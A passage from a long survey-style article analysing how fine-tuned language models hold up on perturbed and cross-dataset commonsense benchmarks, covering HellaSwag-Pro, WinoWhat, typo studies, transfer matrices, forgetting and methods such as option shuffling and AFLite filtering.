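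In critical testing, a person who picks "none of the above" has to judge that every option is bad, whereas the original question only requires choosing the best one. Likelihood scoring also suits this variant badly, because "none of the above" is a remark about the options, not a continuation of the story. Yet even with examples and reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B missed 41% of these questions. Shen and Kejriwal's fine-tuned RoBERTa often kept its old answer when no option was correct, but Qwen's result suggests that a model can have trouble rejecting all the options without being fine-tuned on a test.

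Some variants may also be faulty. In the published example of scenario refinement, the woman decides not to lift the barbell, and the intended answer is again that she "swings and lands in her arms". Pulling the barbell forward makes more sense but counts as wrong. Most items must be clearer than this, since people got 96% of the English variants right.

The reported scores imply that models did only slightly better on variants of questions they had answered correctly than on variants of questions they had missed. On the English questions, Qwen2.5-72B solved 49% of the former and 45% of the latter, while GPT-4o solved 71% and 63%. These gaps should be much larger if a question and its variants tested the same knowledge. Negation and scenario refinement help keep the gaps small because they turn the original right answer into a wrong one, so a model that strongly prefers that answer gains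 on the original and loses on the variant. Still, gaps this small suggest that the drop in accuracy from originals to variants reflects several abilities and can't measure how well a model retains a particular fact.

### Why larger models can lose more

Li and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and robustness across model families. On the English questions, the drop grew from 11.3 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 24.3 for the 72-billion-parameter version, but on the Chinese questions it barely changed (15.6 and 16.1 points).

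Part of the growth occurs because the smallest model scored only 24.5 points above chance on the English originals, so its score had less room to fall. The two models lost similar shares of their margins above chance, 46% and 52%.

Between the smallest and the largest model, accuracy rose by 22.5 points on the English originals and by an average of 19 points on restatement, causal inference, sentence ordering and critical testing. It stayed flat or fell on negation, scenario refinement and reverse conversion. In negation and scenario refinement, the natural ending of the original scene is now a wrong option, and a larger model may be more likely to choose it because it is better at recognising natural endings.

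A difference in style probably distorts the English results on reverse conversion. The right answer is the original HellaSwag description, while Qwen-Max wrote the wrong ones, so likelihood scoring should favour the wrong options. Between the smallest and the largest model, accuracy on this variant fell from 36% to 30% in English but rose from 50% to 65% in Chinese, where recent models wrote all the text.

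### WinoWhat

Rewording alone seems to hurt performance more in *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025), which reworded the WinoGrande validation set so that the blank came at the end of every sentence. Five language models proposed rewordings, and the researchers chose the best one for each sentence, edited 433 by hand and removed 82 faulty items. All the models they tested did worse on the reworded sentences.

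| Model | Original | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 52% | 11 points |
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% | 11 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 58% | 11 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 72% | 62% | 10 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% | 6 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% | 8 points |

Guessing gets 50%, so these losses are large. Llama 2 7B lost more than half of its margin above chance, and Pythia lost nearly all of it. These are open models from 2024 or earlier, and they are far less capable than today's best models.

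The scoring changed along with the wording. In the WinoGrande sentence about the surgeons Sarah and Maria, for example, the usual method puts each name into the blank and compares the probability of the words that follow it:

original score = log p(words after the blank | start of the sentence, option)

A reworded version might end "so the easier cases always went to", followed by the blank. Since nothing comes after the blank, the program has to score the name itself:

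WinoWhat score = log p(option | rest of the sentence)

The original scoring method compares the same words twice, so it doesn't matter how common each name is, whereas the new one compares different words and gives the more common name an advantage whatever the sentence is about. The drop could come from the new wording, the new scoring or both. Gevers and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring could explain it, though they believe the new method better measures whether a model knows what the blank refers to. Asking the model for the letter of an option on both the original and altered questions would keep the scoring constant.

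Abdou and colleagues scored an untuned RoBERTa the same way on original and reworded Winograd sentences, and it lost only about 5 points on the reworded ones. Scoring therefore plausibly accounts for part of the larger drops in WinoWhat, but the models and sentences differ too much to estimate how large that part is.

Memorisation explains little of the drop. Gevers and colleagues searched the public pretraining data of two model families for the original sentences. They found none in Pythia's data, yet Pythia 12B lost 11 points. A public reconstruction of Llama 1's data contained 22 of the sentences, mostly in academic papers, and the Llama 1 models were not significantly better on those. A test on 22 sentences could easily miss a moderate advantage, but so few sentences couldn't cause a 10-point drop.

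Memorisation may matter more for the older Winograd schemas, many of which appear in web text, than for WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are not public. Rewording lowered Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 88% to 66% on 100 Winograd schemas and from 79% to 70% on 100 WinoGrande test sentences.

Pythia is the most useful case for judging fine-tuning because it was pretrained on public text and never tuned afterward. Fine-tuning therefore can't explain its drop, which could be due to either the wording or the scoring.

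### Typing errors

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, from August 2026, measures the effect of a simpler change, typing errors, on PIQA, HellaSwag and BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage. In the main condition, one word in ten contained either a wrong letter from a neighbouring key or two swapped letters. The table shows accuracy before and after the wrong-key errors. The study used 1,000 questions per test for the open models but only 100 for the OpenAI models.

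| Model | PIQA | HellaSwag | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 69% to 55% | 41% to 35% | 85% to 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% to 59% | 49% to 37% | 83% to 72% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 84% to 67% | 69% to 51% | 88% to 81% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% to 73% | 86% to 69% | 88% to 80% |
| GPT-4o | 92% to 78% | 84% to 78% | 90% to 82% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 95% to 79% | 83% to 77% | 88% to 77% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 91% to 83% | 86% to 63% | 89% to 70% |

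On PIQA, every small open model lost 14 to 17 points, and GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode off lost 16. An error may fall on the one or two words that distinguish the solutions. When 30% of words contained an error, all four small models scored close to chance.

Swapped letters hurt the small models about as much as wrong keys did. They hurt the OpenAI models much less. GPT-4o lost no points on PIQA, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning off lost 7 points.

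Adding fillers such as "um" made almost no difference, so longer prompts don't explain the harm. The study attributes it to tokenisation. A familiar word is often a single token, but a misspelling such as "meltde" breaks into fragments that rarely appear together in the model's training data. Among 4,160 cases in which a small model had answered the clean question correctly, more fragmentation made a wrong answer more likely, even after controlling for the extra tokens.

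This weakness depends on how a model splits text into tokens and what it saw in pretraining, so it exists before fine-tuning. It is unknown whether fine-tuning on clean questions makes it worse. The study also had no human participants. People can read text with a typo in every tenth word, but they might also make a few more mistakes on it.

### Formatting and wording in newer models

Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues' evaluation, covers more kinds of change and includes two commercial models that were at or near the frontier in late 2025. Its six multiple-choice tests mostly cover academic knowledge, so its results show how models handle altered prompts in general rather than commonsense tasks in particular. The figures are average drops in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most damaging change of each kind.

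| Change | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in words and spacing | 9.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 21.6 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 14.8 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Paraphrase | 0.0 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 0.4 |

Adding a few spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt lowered the small Llama model's score by more than 20 points but hardly affected the commercial models. Formatting changes seem to affect mostly open models, particularly the smaller ones, while damaged words still lower the scores of the best models tested. But Brittlebench by default gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, so these losses don't mean that an occasional typo would matter much.

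Paraphrasing the questions lowered GPT-5's score by nearly 6 points but barely lowered the other models' scores. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and don't explain the difference.

Small differences between models are unreliable when questions are altered. A single type of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. The ranking of an untuned model and a fine-tuned one could also change if the gain from fine-tuning is only a few points.

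### Reasoning before answering

Hanna and Feng reordered the answer options and found that written reasoning can make a model more accurate without making its answers more stable. For other kinds of changes, the effect of written reasoning depends on whether the model can still read the question properly.

In HellaSwag-Pro, asking the open models to reason in English without examples lowered their average accuracy on the variants from 44.8% to 37.6%, while giving them three solved examples raised it to 65.5%. The drop was largely due to formatting failures. DeepSeek-67B answered 41% of the English variants correctly when scored by likelihood. Its accuracy fell to 11%, well below chance, when it reasoned without examples, and rose to 71% when it reasoned with them.

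The rise to 65.5% isn't due to reasoning alone, because the prompt also gained examples and the scoring switched from likelihood to written answers. Li and colleagues say that reasoning and examples strengthen robustness, but they compare prompts only by accuracy on the variants. The models may also have improved on the original questions, so the drop in accuracy from originals to variants may have shrunk by less than these figures suggest.

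Reasoning reduces the drop in accuracy much less when the text is damaged. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with typos, deleted function words and extra spaces. Reasoning made the model more accurate, but the average drop caused by these changes only shrank from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, reasoning had mixed effects on how far scores fell when questions contained wrong-key errors. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing, its drop on PIQA shrank from 15 points to 7, while its drop on HellaSwag went from 6 to 7. GPT-5.4's reasoning mode cut the drop on PIQA from 16 points to 8 but raised the drop on HellaSwag from 6 to 23. The study's conclusion that reasoning amplifies the damage is too strong, because the results point in opposite directions on the two commonsense tests and each drop, measured on 100 questions, could easily be off by several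 points.

One possible explanation for these results is that reasoning helps when a variant requires an extra step, such as working out how "not" affects the options, but can't reliably help when a typo has removed a word the reasoning needs.

### Easy questions asked repeatedly

By late 2026 the best models rarely fail an easy question on a single try, so researchers have begun to measure how often models answer correctly every time. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 families of four closely related questions. One question asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Variants within a family rename things, reorder clauses or change the picture, and the right answer may change too.

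The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, they averaged 86%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models did far worse, with the lowest scoring about 19%.

The stricter measure works as follows. Each model answers every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all right is

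C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from n. The score for a family is the product of this value over its four questions. Suppose a model makes one mistake in 24 answers. Three questions have six right answers and count as 1, while the fourth has five and counts as 5/15. The family therefore scores 33%, although 96% of the answers were right.

By this standard, 86% is a good score. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The best models do much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated on particular questions.

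Kelly and colleagues also chose only questions that produced at least one error from a panel of recent models, which makes failures more common than they would be on a random set of easy questions. Most of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the questions were selected mainly for errors by earlier models.

Results on the exam are also weak evidence about performance on the commonsense tests discussed so far. Only 16 of its 544 questions are about common sense and physical reasoning, 58% include a picture, and errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

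It is also unknown how consistent people would be. Four people tried the first question in each family once, and their individual accuracy was 90.8%, below the best models' accuracy on a single try. If people's mistakes were random and the variants equally hard, one person would get all four questions in a family right about 68% of the time.

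## Testing on a different commonsense dataset

Most of the experiments so far alter the questions of a single dataset. Researchers can also fine-tune a model on one commonsense dataset and test it on another with different quirks. For example, the clumsy machine-written endings that give away many HellaSwag answers don't appear in PIQA, where people wrote both solutions. A model that learned common sense from HellaSwag should do better on PIQA than it did before fine-tuning, while a model that only learned to spot clumsy endings should not.

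This reasoning assumes that the two datasets test much the same ability. Even benchmarks of related abilities can differ a lot. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared models' scores on commonsense tests with their scores on tests of pragmatics, which is how people use and interpret language in context. Models with good commonsense scores did better on only a few of the pragmatics tests, such as one about false beliefs.

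### RoBERTa on five datasets

Kejriwal and Shen trained a publicly available system built from RoBERTa models separately on five datasets: HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQA, aNLI (the test of choosing between two explanations) and CycIC. CycIC has five options per question and covers time, places, everyday objects and simple logic. In one CycIC item, Rob honoured Will, Cliff maligned him, and the system must choose who made Will feel happy.

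They then tested each trained model on all five datasets, changing the layout of the questions where necessary but not their content. The columns below show accuracy on each test.

| Trained on | Training questions | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | Social IQA | CycIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 169,654 | 81.9% | 61.1% | 70.2% | 53.1% | 44.2% |
| HellaSwag | 39,905 | 68.1% | 83.5% | 69.9% | 51.5% | 35.1% |
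| PIQA | 16,113 | 68.0% | 56.4% | 75.6% | 51.0% | 37.1% |
| Social IQA | 33,410 | 68.8% | 60.4% | 68.7% | 76.9% | 50.8% |
| CycIC | 6,570 | 62.8% | 49.0% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 81.1% |
| Guessing | – | 50% | 25% | 50% | 33.3% | 20% |

On every test, the model trained on that test's own dataset did best. Kejriwal and Shen measured how far the others fell short:

performance loss = (A_own − A_other) / A_own

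Here A_own is the accuracy of the model trained on the dataset being tested, and A_other is the accuracy of a model trained on a different dataset. The aNLI model's loss on HellaSwag is (83.5 − 61.1) / 83.5, or 27%. The losses ranged from 7% for the aNLI model on PIQA to 57% for the HellaSwag model on CycIC.

Kejriwal and Shen had expected larger losses on tests with a narrow subject. But PIQA, which covers only the physical world, had the smallest loss whichever other dataset the model had trained on. They rejected the idea that PIQA was easier, because models trained on PIQA and Social IQA got similar scores on their own tests. They concluded that the models had probably picked up biases in the datasets and were not generalising.

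Those similar scores reflect different levels of performance, because guessing gets 50% on PIQA and only 33.3% on Social IQA. Subtracting chance from both accuracies considerably changes the aNLI model's losses.

| Test | Published loss | Loss with chance removed |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Social IQA | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| CycIC | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The order stays the same, but the loss on PIQA triples. For the model trained on CycIC, the correction removes most of the differences between tests. Its published losses range from 17% to 41%, and its corrected losses from 50% to 63%.

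CycIC was also the worst training set for each of the other four tests, while aNLI was the best for three of them. Size may explain this as much as content does, because aNLI has about 26 times as many training questions as CycIC. Kejriwal and Shen thought even CycIC was large enough, but Elazar and colleagues found that RoBERTa barely improved on WinoGrande pairs until it had trained on more than 4,000 examples.

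### Significance and shared mistakes

Kejriwal and Shen checked their results with two kinds of t-test. The paired tests compared models on the same questions, and the model trained on the test's own dataset always did significantly better at the 99% level. The unpaired tests compared each model's accuracy on its own test with its accuracy on the others. Most of these differences were also significant at 99%, but the HellaSwag model's scores on HellaSwag and aNLI reportedly did not differ significantly even at 90%. This is puzzling, because 83.5% on 10,042 questions and 68.1% on 1,532 are about 12 standard errors apart. Significance tests can rule out sampling noise, but they can't show why a model did worse.

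Kejriwal and Shen also ran a consistency analysis. For each test, they took the questions that the model trained on the same dataset had answered correctly, and counted how many of the other four models also got them right. The percentages below come from their counts.

| Test | All four right | Some right | All four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 41% | 54% | 5% |
| HellaSwag | 29% | 60% | 11% |
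| PIQA | 51% | 45% | 4% |
| Social IQA | 20% | 69% | 11% |
| CycIC | 13% | 65% | 22% |

Each question in aNLI and PIQA has only two options, so whenever all four models were wrong, they had to give the same wrong answer. Kejriwal and Shen suggested that this agreement might reflect a "choice bias", a preference for certain options whatever the question, but it would occur even without one.

HellaSwag gives better evidence that the models share preferences. The four models chose the same wrong ending on 340 of the 934 questions they all missed, or 36%. Models choosing independently among three wrong endings would agree about 4% of the time. The shared preferences may come from pretraining, since all the models started from RoBERTa, or from questions with a second reasonable ending.

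Some of the shared mistakes were on very easy questions. One CycIC item asks whether an oven, a cargo aircraft, a bicycle, a desk or a bookcase is usually the biggest. A person could answer this without practice on CycIC, but only the CycIC model got it right. The other four models all chose the same wrong object.

Training on the same dataset as the test sometimes hurt too. The PIQA model missed a question about whether to run carrots under boiling or cold water before cooking them, which the other four models got right. Of the 449 PIQA questions it missed, the other four all answered 55 correctly.

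### The missing untuned model

The matrix has no row for an untuned model, so it doesn't show whether training on one dataset helped or harmed performance on the others. The model trained on aNLI scored 53.1% on Social IQA, a performance loss of 31%. That loss would be the same whether RoBERTa scored 45% without any commonsense training, in which case training on aNLI added about 8 points, or 60%, in which case it removed about 7.

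Zhang and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large without fine-tuning, using text likelihood to choose its answers, and it got 67.6% on PIQA and 47.3% on Social IQA. Running the fine-tuned system before its training wouldn't give a useful baseline, because its untrained classification head would give essentially random answers.

Compared with those scores, training on aNLI, HellaSwag or Social IQA slightly raised accuracy on PIQA, while training on CycIC lowered it by about 5 points. Training on each of the other four datasets raised accuracy on Social IQA by 2 to 6 points, and training on Social IQA itself raised it by about 30. The systems and scoring rules differ, so these comparisons could easily be off by several points, but they suggest that training has a small general benefit and a much larger one specific to the training dataset.

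Branco and colleagues ran a similar test with RoBERTa-large, again without an untuned row.

| Trained on | ARCT | ARC | PIQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCT | 83.1% | 31.0% | 57.1% | 29.3% |
| ARC | 58.9% | 43.5% | 62.7% | 34.3% |
| PIQA | 59.7% | 23.0% | 79.5% | 55.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 62.7% | 38.4% | 68.7% | 73.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 20% |

Fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA transferred best to each of the other datasets. Branco and colleagues link this to its broad subject matter and to their earlier finding that models couldn't answer its questions from the options alone. The model fine-tuned on PIQA scored below chance on ARC, but the gap was small enough that guessing could explain it.

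Yet fine-tuning on PIQA, which they suspected of containing shortcuts, improved CommonsenseQA results the most. It led to a score of 55.2%, 10 points above the 45.0% that Zhang and colleagues measured for RoBERTa-large without fine-tuning. Evidently, a model can still learn something useful for other datasets from one that contains shortcuts.

The models trained on ARC and ARCT scored well below 45.0% on CommonsenseQA. Training may have damaged their knowledge, but ARC has only about 1,100 training questions. That may have been too few for the model trained on it to learn how to score options, even if its knowledge was intact.

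### Newer studies with an untuned baseline

In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison by testing models before and after fine-tuning. They used LoRA to fine-tune nine instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, each on one dataset in one language. The datasets were HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions) and Global-MMLU (a multilingual test of academic knowledge). The table shows the average change in points when the training and test languages were the same.

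| Trained on | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA | Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | – | +0.36 | −0.15 | +2.55 |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.24 | – | −0.01 | +3.09 |
| TruthfulQA | +1.24 | −0.43 | – | +2.71 |
| Global-MMLU | +0.09 | +0.14 | −0.14 | – |

Accuracy rose by 0.81 points on average, but it fell by at least one point in 11.4% of cases. Training on one dataset therefore helped little on the others and seldom reduced accuracy much.

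The models also had little to transfer, since each trained on fewer than 300 examples and the reported averages imply a gain of only about 2 points on the dataset it trained on. Scores on Global-MMLU rose more after training on HellaSwag than after training on Global-MMLU in another language, which added 0.69 points. The gain therefore probably didn't come from academic knowledge, and may have come from practice at answering multiple-choice questions.

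Larger gains don't necessarily transfer better. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train small models on questions about what people know and believe. The models improved greatly on the datasets they had trained on. On OpenToM, which none of them had trained on, they scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untuned model scored 59.2%. In the worst case, training on ExploreToM lowered accuracy on another dataset, FANToM, from 27% to 14.5%.

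Fine-tuning can help or hurt performance on a different dataset, depending on the training examples. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on CommonGen, the sentence-writing test. The model then did poorly on other writing tasks, such as explaining why a statement defies common sense, and often made things up. The researchers also built a synthetic dataset from CommonGen's concepts, and a model trained on it wrote better answers than the untuned model. Both datasets started from the same concepts, so the sentences probably mattered more than the subject matter.

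Few-shot prompting is another possible baseline. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuned specialist models lost their lead on unfamiliar kinds of data, while models that learned from examples in the prompt held up better. Awadalla and colleagues found much the same in reading comprehension.

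### Training on several datasets at once

Training on a mix of datasets should make shortcuts less useful, because a cue that works on PIQA will often fail on Social IQA. The many studies that use Commonsense-170K, such as *DT-LoRA*, can't show whether it does, because they test on the same eight datasets they train on. A better experiment would train on seven, test on the eighth, and compare the result with the untuned model's.

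The same problem affects *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025), which trained models that take both images and text. Models trained only to judge towers of blocks failed at causal reasoning, and models trained only on causal reasoning failed to judge the towers. Models trained on both tasks did well on both. This shows that a model can learn the two tasks together with little loss, but not that training on both prepares it for a third.

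Zhang and colleagues' artificial questions come closer to a real test of transfer, because they include none of the benchmarks' own training questions. Training on them improved RoBERTa-large most on CommonsenseQA and Social IQA, which drew on some of the same databases, and least on WinoGrande.

### When fine-tuning lowers accuracy elsewhere

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many studies of generalisation actually measure retention, meaning whether a model keeps the abilities it already had. Severe loss of these abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. Even perfect retention doesn't show that a model has gained any common sense.

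Recent estimates of forgetting vary widely. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning lowered general-capability scores by 33.2 points on average. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found that much of this forgetting depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size, the number of examples per update. They used two combinations of these settings to train Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools.

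| Qwen2.5-7B | Tool use | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Writing code | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2% | 62.0% | 71.0% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Low learning rate, small batches | 66.3% | 61.1% | 71.8% | 61.2% | 69.9% |
| High learning rate, large batches | 67.4% | 58.3% | 73.3% | 47.4% | 40.1% |

The more aggressive settings raised the tool-use score by one point but lowered the instruction-following score by 30. The commonsense scores changed much less, and the WinoGrande score improved. In other runs at the highest learning rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tasks that require a free-form answer, compared with 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests and similar formats.

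The stable HellaSwag score is weak evidence that common sense survived, since models can often choose the same ending without reading the description. WinoGrande is more convincing because its answers depend on the sentence. The model may also have kept abilities that it no longer used properly in free-form answers. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites an earlier study that supports this explanation, which found that fine-tuning distorts how a model infers its task and doesn't erase its abilities. Joshi and colleagues suggest checking this by testing the same abilities with both multiple-choice and free-form questions.

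Fine-tuning can lower a small model's commonsense accuracy even on multiple-choice tests. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) trained all the weights of Gemma 3 1B on questions about compass directions, in 11 variants. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to between 65.3% and 70.3% on PIQA, and from 35.2% to between 27.0% and 30.8% on ARC-Challenge. Guessing gets about 25% on ARC-Challenge, so the worst variant lost roughly four fifths of its margin over chance there. The paper describes the damage as minor because the scores stayed far above chance, which is true of PIQA but not of ARC-Challenge.

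*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) measured forgetting on PIQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets after training Llama 2 7B on mathematics. It excluded WinoGrande and BoolQ because the model improved on both. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing how much forgetting different training methods cause, but it overstates the average harm that mathematics training does to commonsense scores.

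## Training methods meant to make the gain more robust

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards correct answers even when the model reaches them through shortcuts. To discourage shortcuts, researchers have changed the training questions, the way a model reads the options, the weights after training, and what the model has to write. Most tested these methods on tasks other than commonsense questions, and few measured how much of the gain from fine-tuning survived perturbation. Training on known perturbations, such as reordered options or misspelled words, may teach a model to handle only those changes.

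### Shuffling the options

The simplest remedy for a letter shortcut, like the one BLOOM apparently learned in CORECODE, is to shuffle the options each time a question appears in training and change the target letter to match, so that the letter carries no information about the answer.

In November 2026, Khan and Logesh L measured the effect of shuffling the answer options. They used Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that scores a marker beside each option instead of writing an answer, and gave it 951 questions with the options in three to six different orders. The questions asked for things like the topic of a message or the type of a hardware fault, so the study did not test common sense.

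| Version of the model | Flip rate | Accuracy | Favourite against least favourite position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 69.1% | 4.9 times |
| Fine-tuned, fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% | 1.4 times |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled | 7.2% | 86.3% | 2.2 times |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled, parallel layout | 0.5% | 86.0% | 1.2 times |

Fine-tuning alone produced most of the improvement. How much shuffling added is uncertain, because the flip rate ranged from 7.2% to 9.6% over four shuffled training runs and from 8.6% to 13.8% over three unshuffled ones. The correct answers in the training data were already spread evenly over the positions, so shuffling would probably matter more on a dataset where they are not, like CORECODE's.

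The last column comes from questions with 12 identical options, where any preference must be for a position. The shuffled model still gave the most probable position 2.2 times the probability of the least probable. Shuffling evidently taught it to use the content of the options when they differed, but didn't remove its preference for certain positions.

The parallel layout starts every option at the same position number and keeps the options from influencing each other while the main network processes them, so their order has almost no effect.

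### Set-based prompting and the margin loss

*Order Independence With Finetuning* (Brown and McIlroy, 2025) applies a similar idea to a language model. Set-based prompting gives the options parallel position numbers and changes the attention mechanism so that no option comes before another, so reordering them can't change the answer. The model wasn't pretrained on such input, so its accuracy can fall.

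Brown and McIlroy therefore fine-tuned two versions of Llama-2-7B on MMLU questions in this format, using LoRA, and tested them on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge as well. They compared two losses. Their cross-entropy loss only made the text of the correct answer more probable. It ignored the wrong answers, unlike the usual loss over letters or options. The other was a margin loss:

L = max(0, m − (p − max(n₁, …, nₖ)))

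Here p is the average log probability per token of the correct answer, n₁ to nₖ are the same averages for the wrong answers, and m is the lead the correct answer should have. Suppose m is 1, the correct answer scores −2.0 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores −2.3. The lead is 0.3, so the loss is 0.7. Once the lead reaches 1, the loss is zero and the question stops changing the weights.

Training with the margin loss raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA in the set format above the share of questions that the original model got right in at least one of two orders, which is a demanding baseline. Training with cross-entropy lowered accuracy, which fits Sood and Savelka's poor results from training only on correct endings.

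The models had not been trained on CommonsenseQA, so the improvement transferred to a new dataset. The method's drawbacks compared with ordinary fine-tuning are less clear. Brown and McIlroy also fine-tuned models on ordinary prompts, but the main comparison tested those models in the set format, which was not in their training. The method deals only with order, so a reworded question could still change the answer.

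### Training on perturbed questions

Another remedy is to add perturbed questions to the training data. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, tested whether training on one kind of perturbation helps with others. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a table of facts, contradicts it or does neither, which is not a commonsense task.

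They took a RoBERTa-large model already fine-tuned on this task and trained it further on either 500 examples of one perturbation or 500 examples of each of the five perturbations. The columns show accuracy on each kind of test.

| Extra training | Original | Typos | Negation | Numbers | Places | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 57.3% | 46.9% | 67.2% | 70.2% | 67.1% |
| Typos | 75.3% | 59.2% | 43.7% | 64.3% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
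| Negation | 66.9% | 52.8% | 71.9% | 69.6% | 69.7% | 62.4% |
| Numbers | 62.1% | 47.3% | 49.6% | 85.4% | 83.0% | 57.6% |
| Places | 55.8% | 47.4% | 53.9% | 84.6% | 86.1% | 53.5% |
| Paraphrase | 73.6% | 58.3% | 40.8% | 70.3% | 67.8% | 66.8% |
| All five, mixed | 72.6% | 57.0% | 66.1% | 82.0% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Large gains transferred only between changed numbers and changed places. Training on changed places raised accuracy on changed numbers by 17 points but lowered accuracy on the original questions by the same amount. In the published examples, changing a number or a place turns a true statement into a false one. If most of the edits did this, the model may have learned a new shortcut of answering "contradiction" more often, which would raise its accuracy on both kinds of edit and lower it on the original questions.

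Mixed training avoided the loss on the original questions and raised accuracy on the perturbed ones by 8.5 points on average. The entire gain came from changes to negation, numbers and places, which often change the answer. Accuracy on typos and paraphrases fell slightly. Training on the five perturbations one after another worked less well because training on later ones undid what the model had learned from earlier ones.

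Gupta and colleagues also tested swapped words, a perturbation not used in training, and report that mixed training helped there too. This is evidence against the objection, but the test had only about 100 statements.

In their experiments with prompts, most of the improvement that looks like wider carry-over did not come from learning about typos. GPT-3.5 averaged 57.6% on the perturbed statements without examples, 64.2% with solved examples that had no perturbations, and 67.1% when the prompt described typos and gave solved examples.

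The best evidence for commonsense questions comes from COM2SENSE, where training on complete pairs of contrasting sentences doubled DeBERTa's pair score. The test pairs contained the same kind of edit as the training pairs, so this result doesn't show whether the gain extends to other kinds of edits.

### Filtering out easy questions

Researchers can also remove questions that a model could answer through a shortcut. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a program for this called AFLite, which works as follows:

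1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on a small part of the dataset (6,000 of about 53,000 questions for WinoGrande) and discard that part. Use the model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.
2. Train many simple linear classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random part of the questions, and let each one predict the answers to the rest.
3. Give every question a score, which is its number of correct predictions divided by its total number of predictions.
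4. Remove the questions with the highest scores, as long as they exceed a threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining questions, until few exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) used a threshold of 0.8 to filter questions about the timing of events, so it would remove a question that simple classifiers got right nine times out of ten. The idea is that a simple classifier can't do much reasoning, so a question it keeps getting right probably contains a clue that gives away the answer.

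Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) tested whether models trained on filtered data do better on other test sets in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. They used SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained separate RoBERTa-large models on all 550,000 examples, on the 182,000 left after filtering, and on 182,000 picked at random. The main test, HANS, has pairs of sentences that share most of their words although one doesn't follow from the other.

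| Test | All examples | Random subset | Filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, shared words | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, shared sequence of words | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, shared phrase | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Items that need world knowledge or common sense | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |

Filtering clearly reduced the model's reliance on shared words. The random subset did best on the last row, the only one about common sense, though the differences are small.

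Filtering also removes questions that are easy for good reasons. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI more strictly, human accuracy fell from 88.1% on the original questions to 77.8% on those that remained, and RoBERTa's fell from 92.6% to 62.6%.

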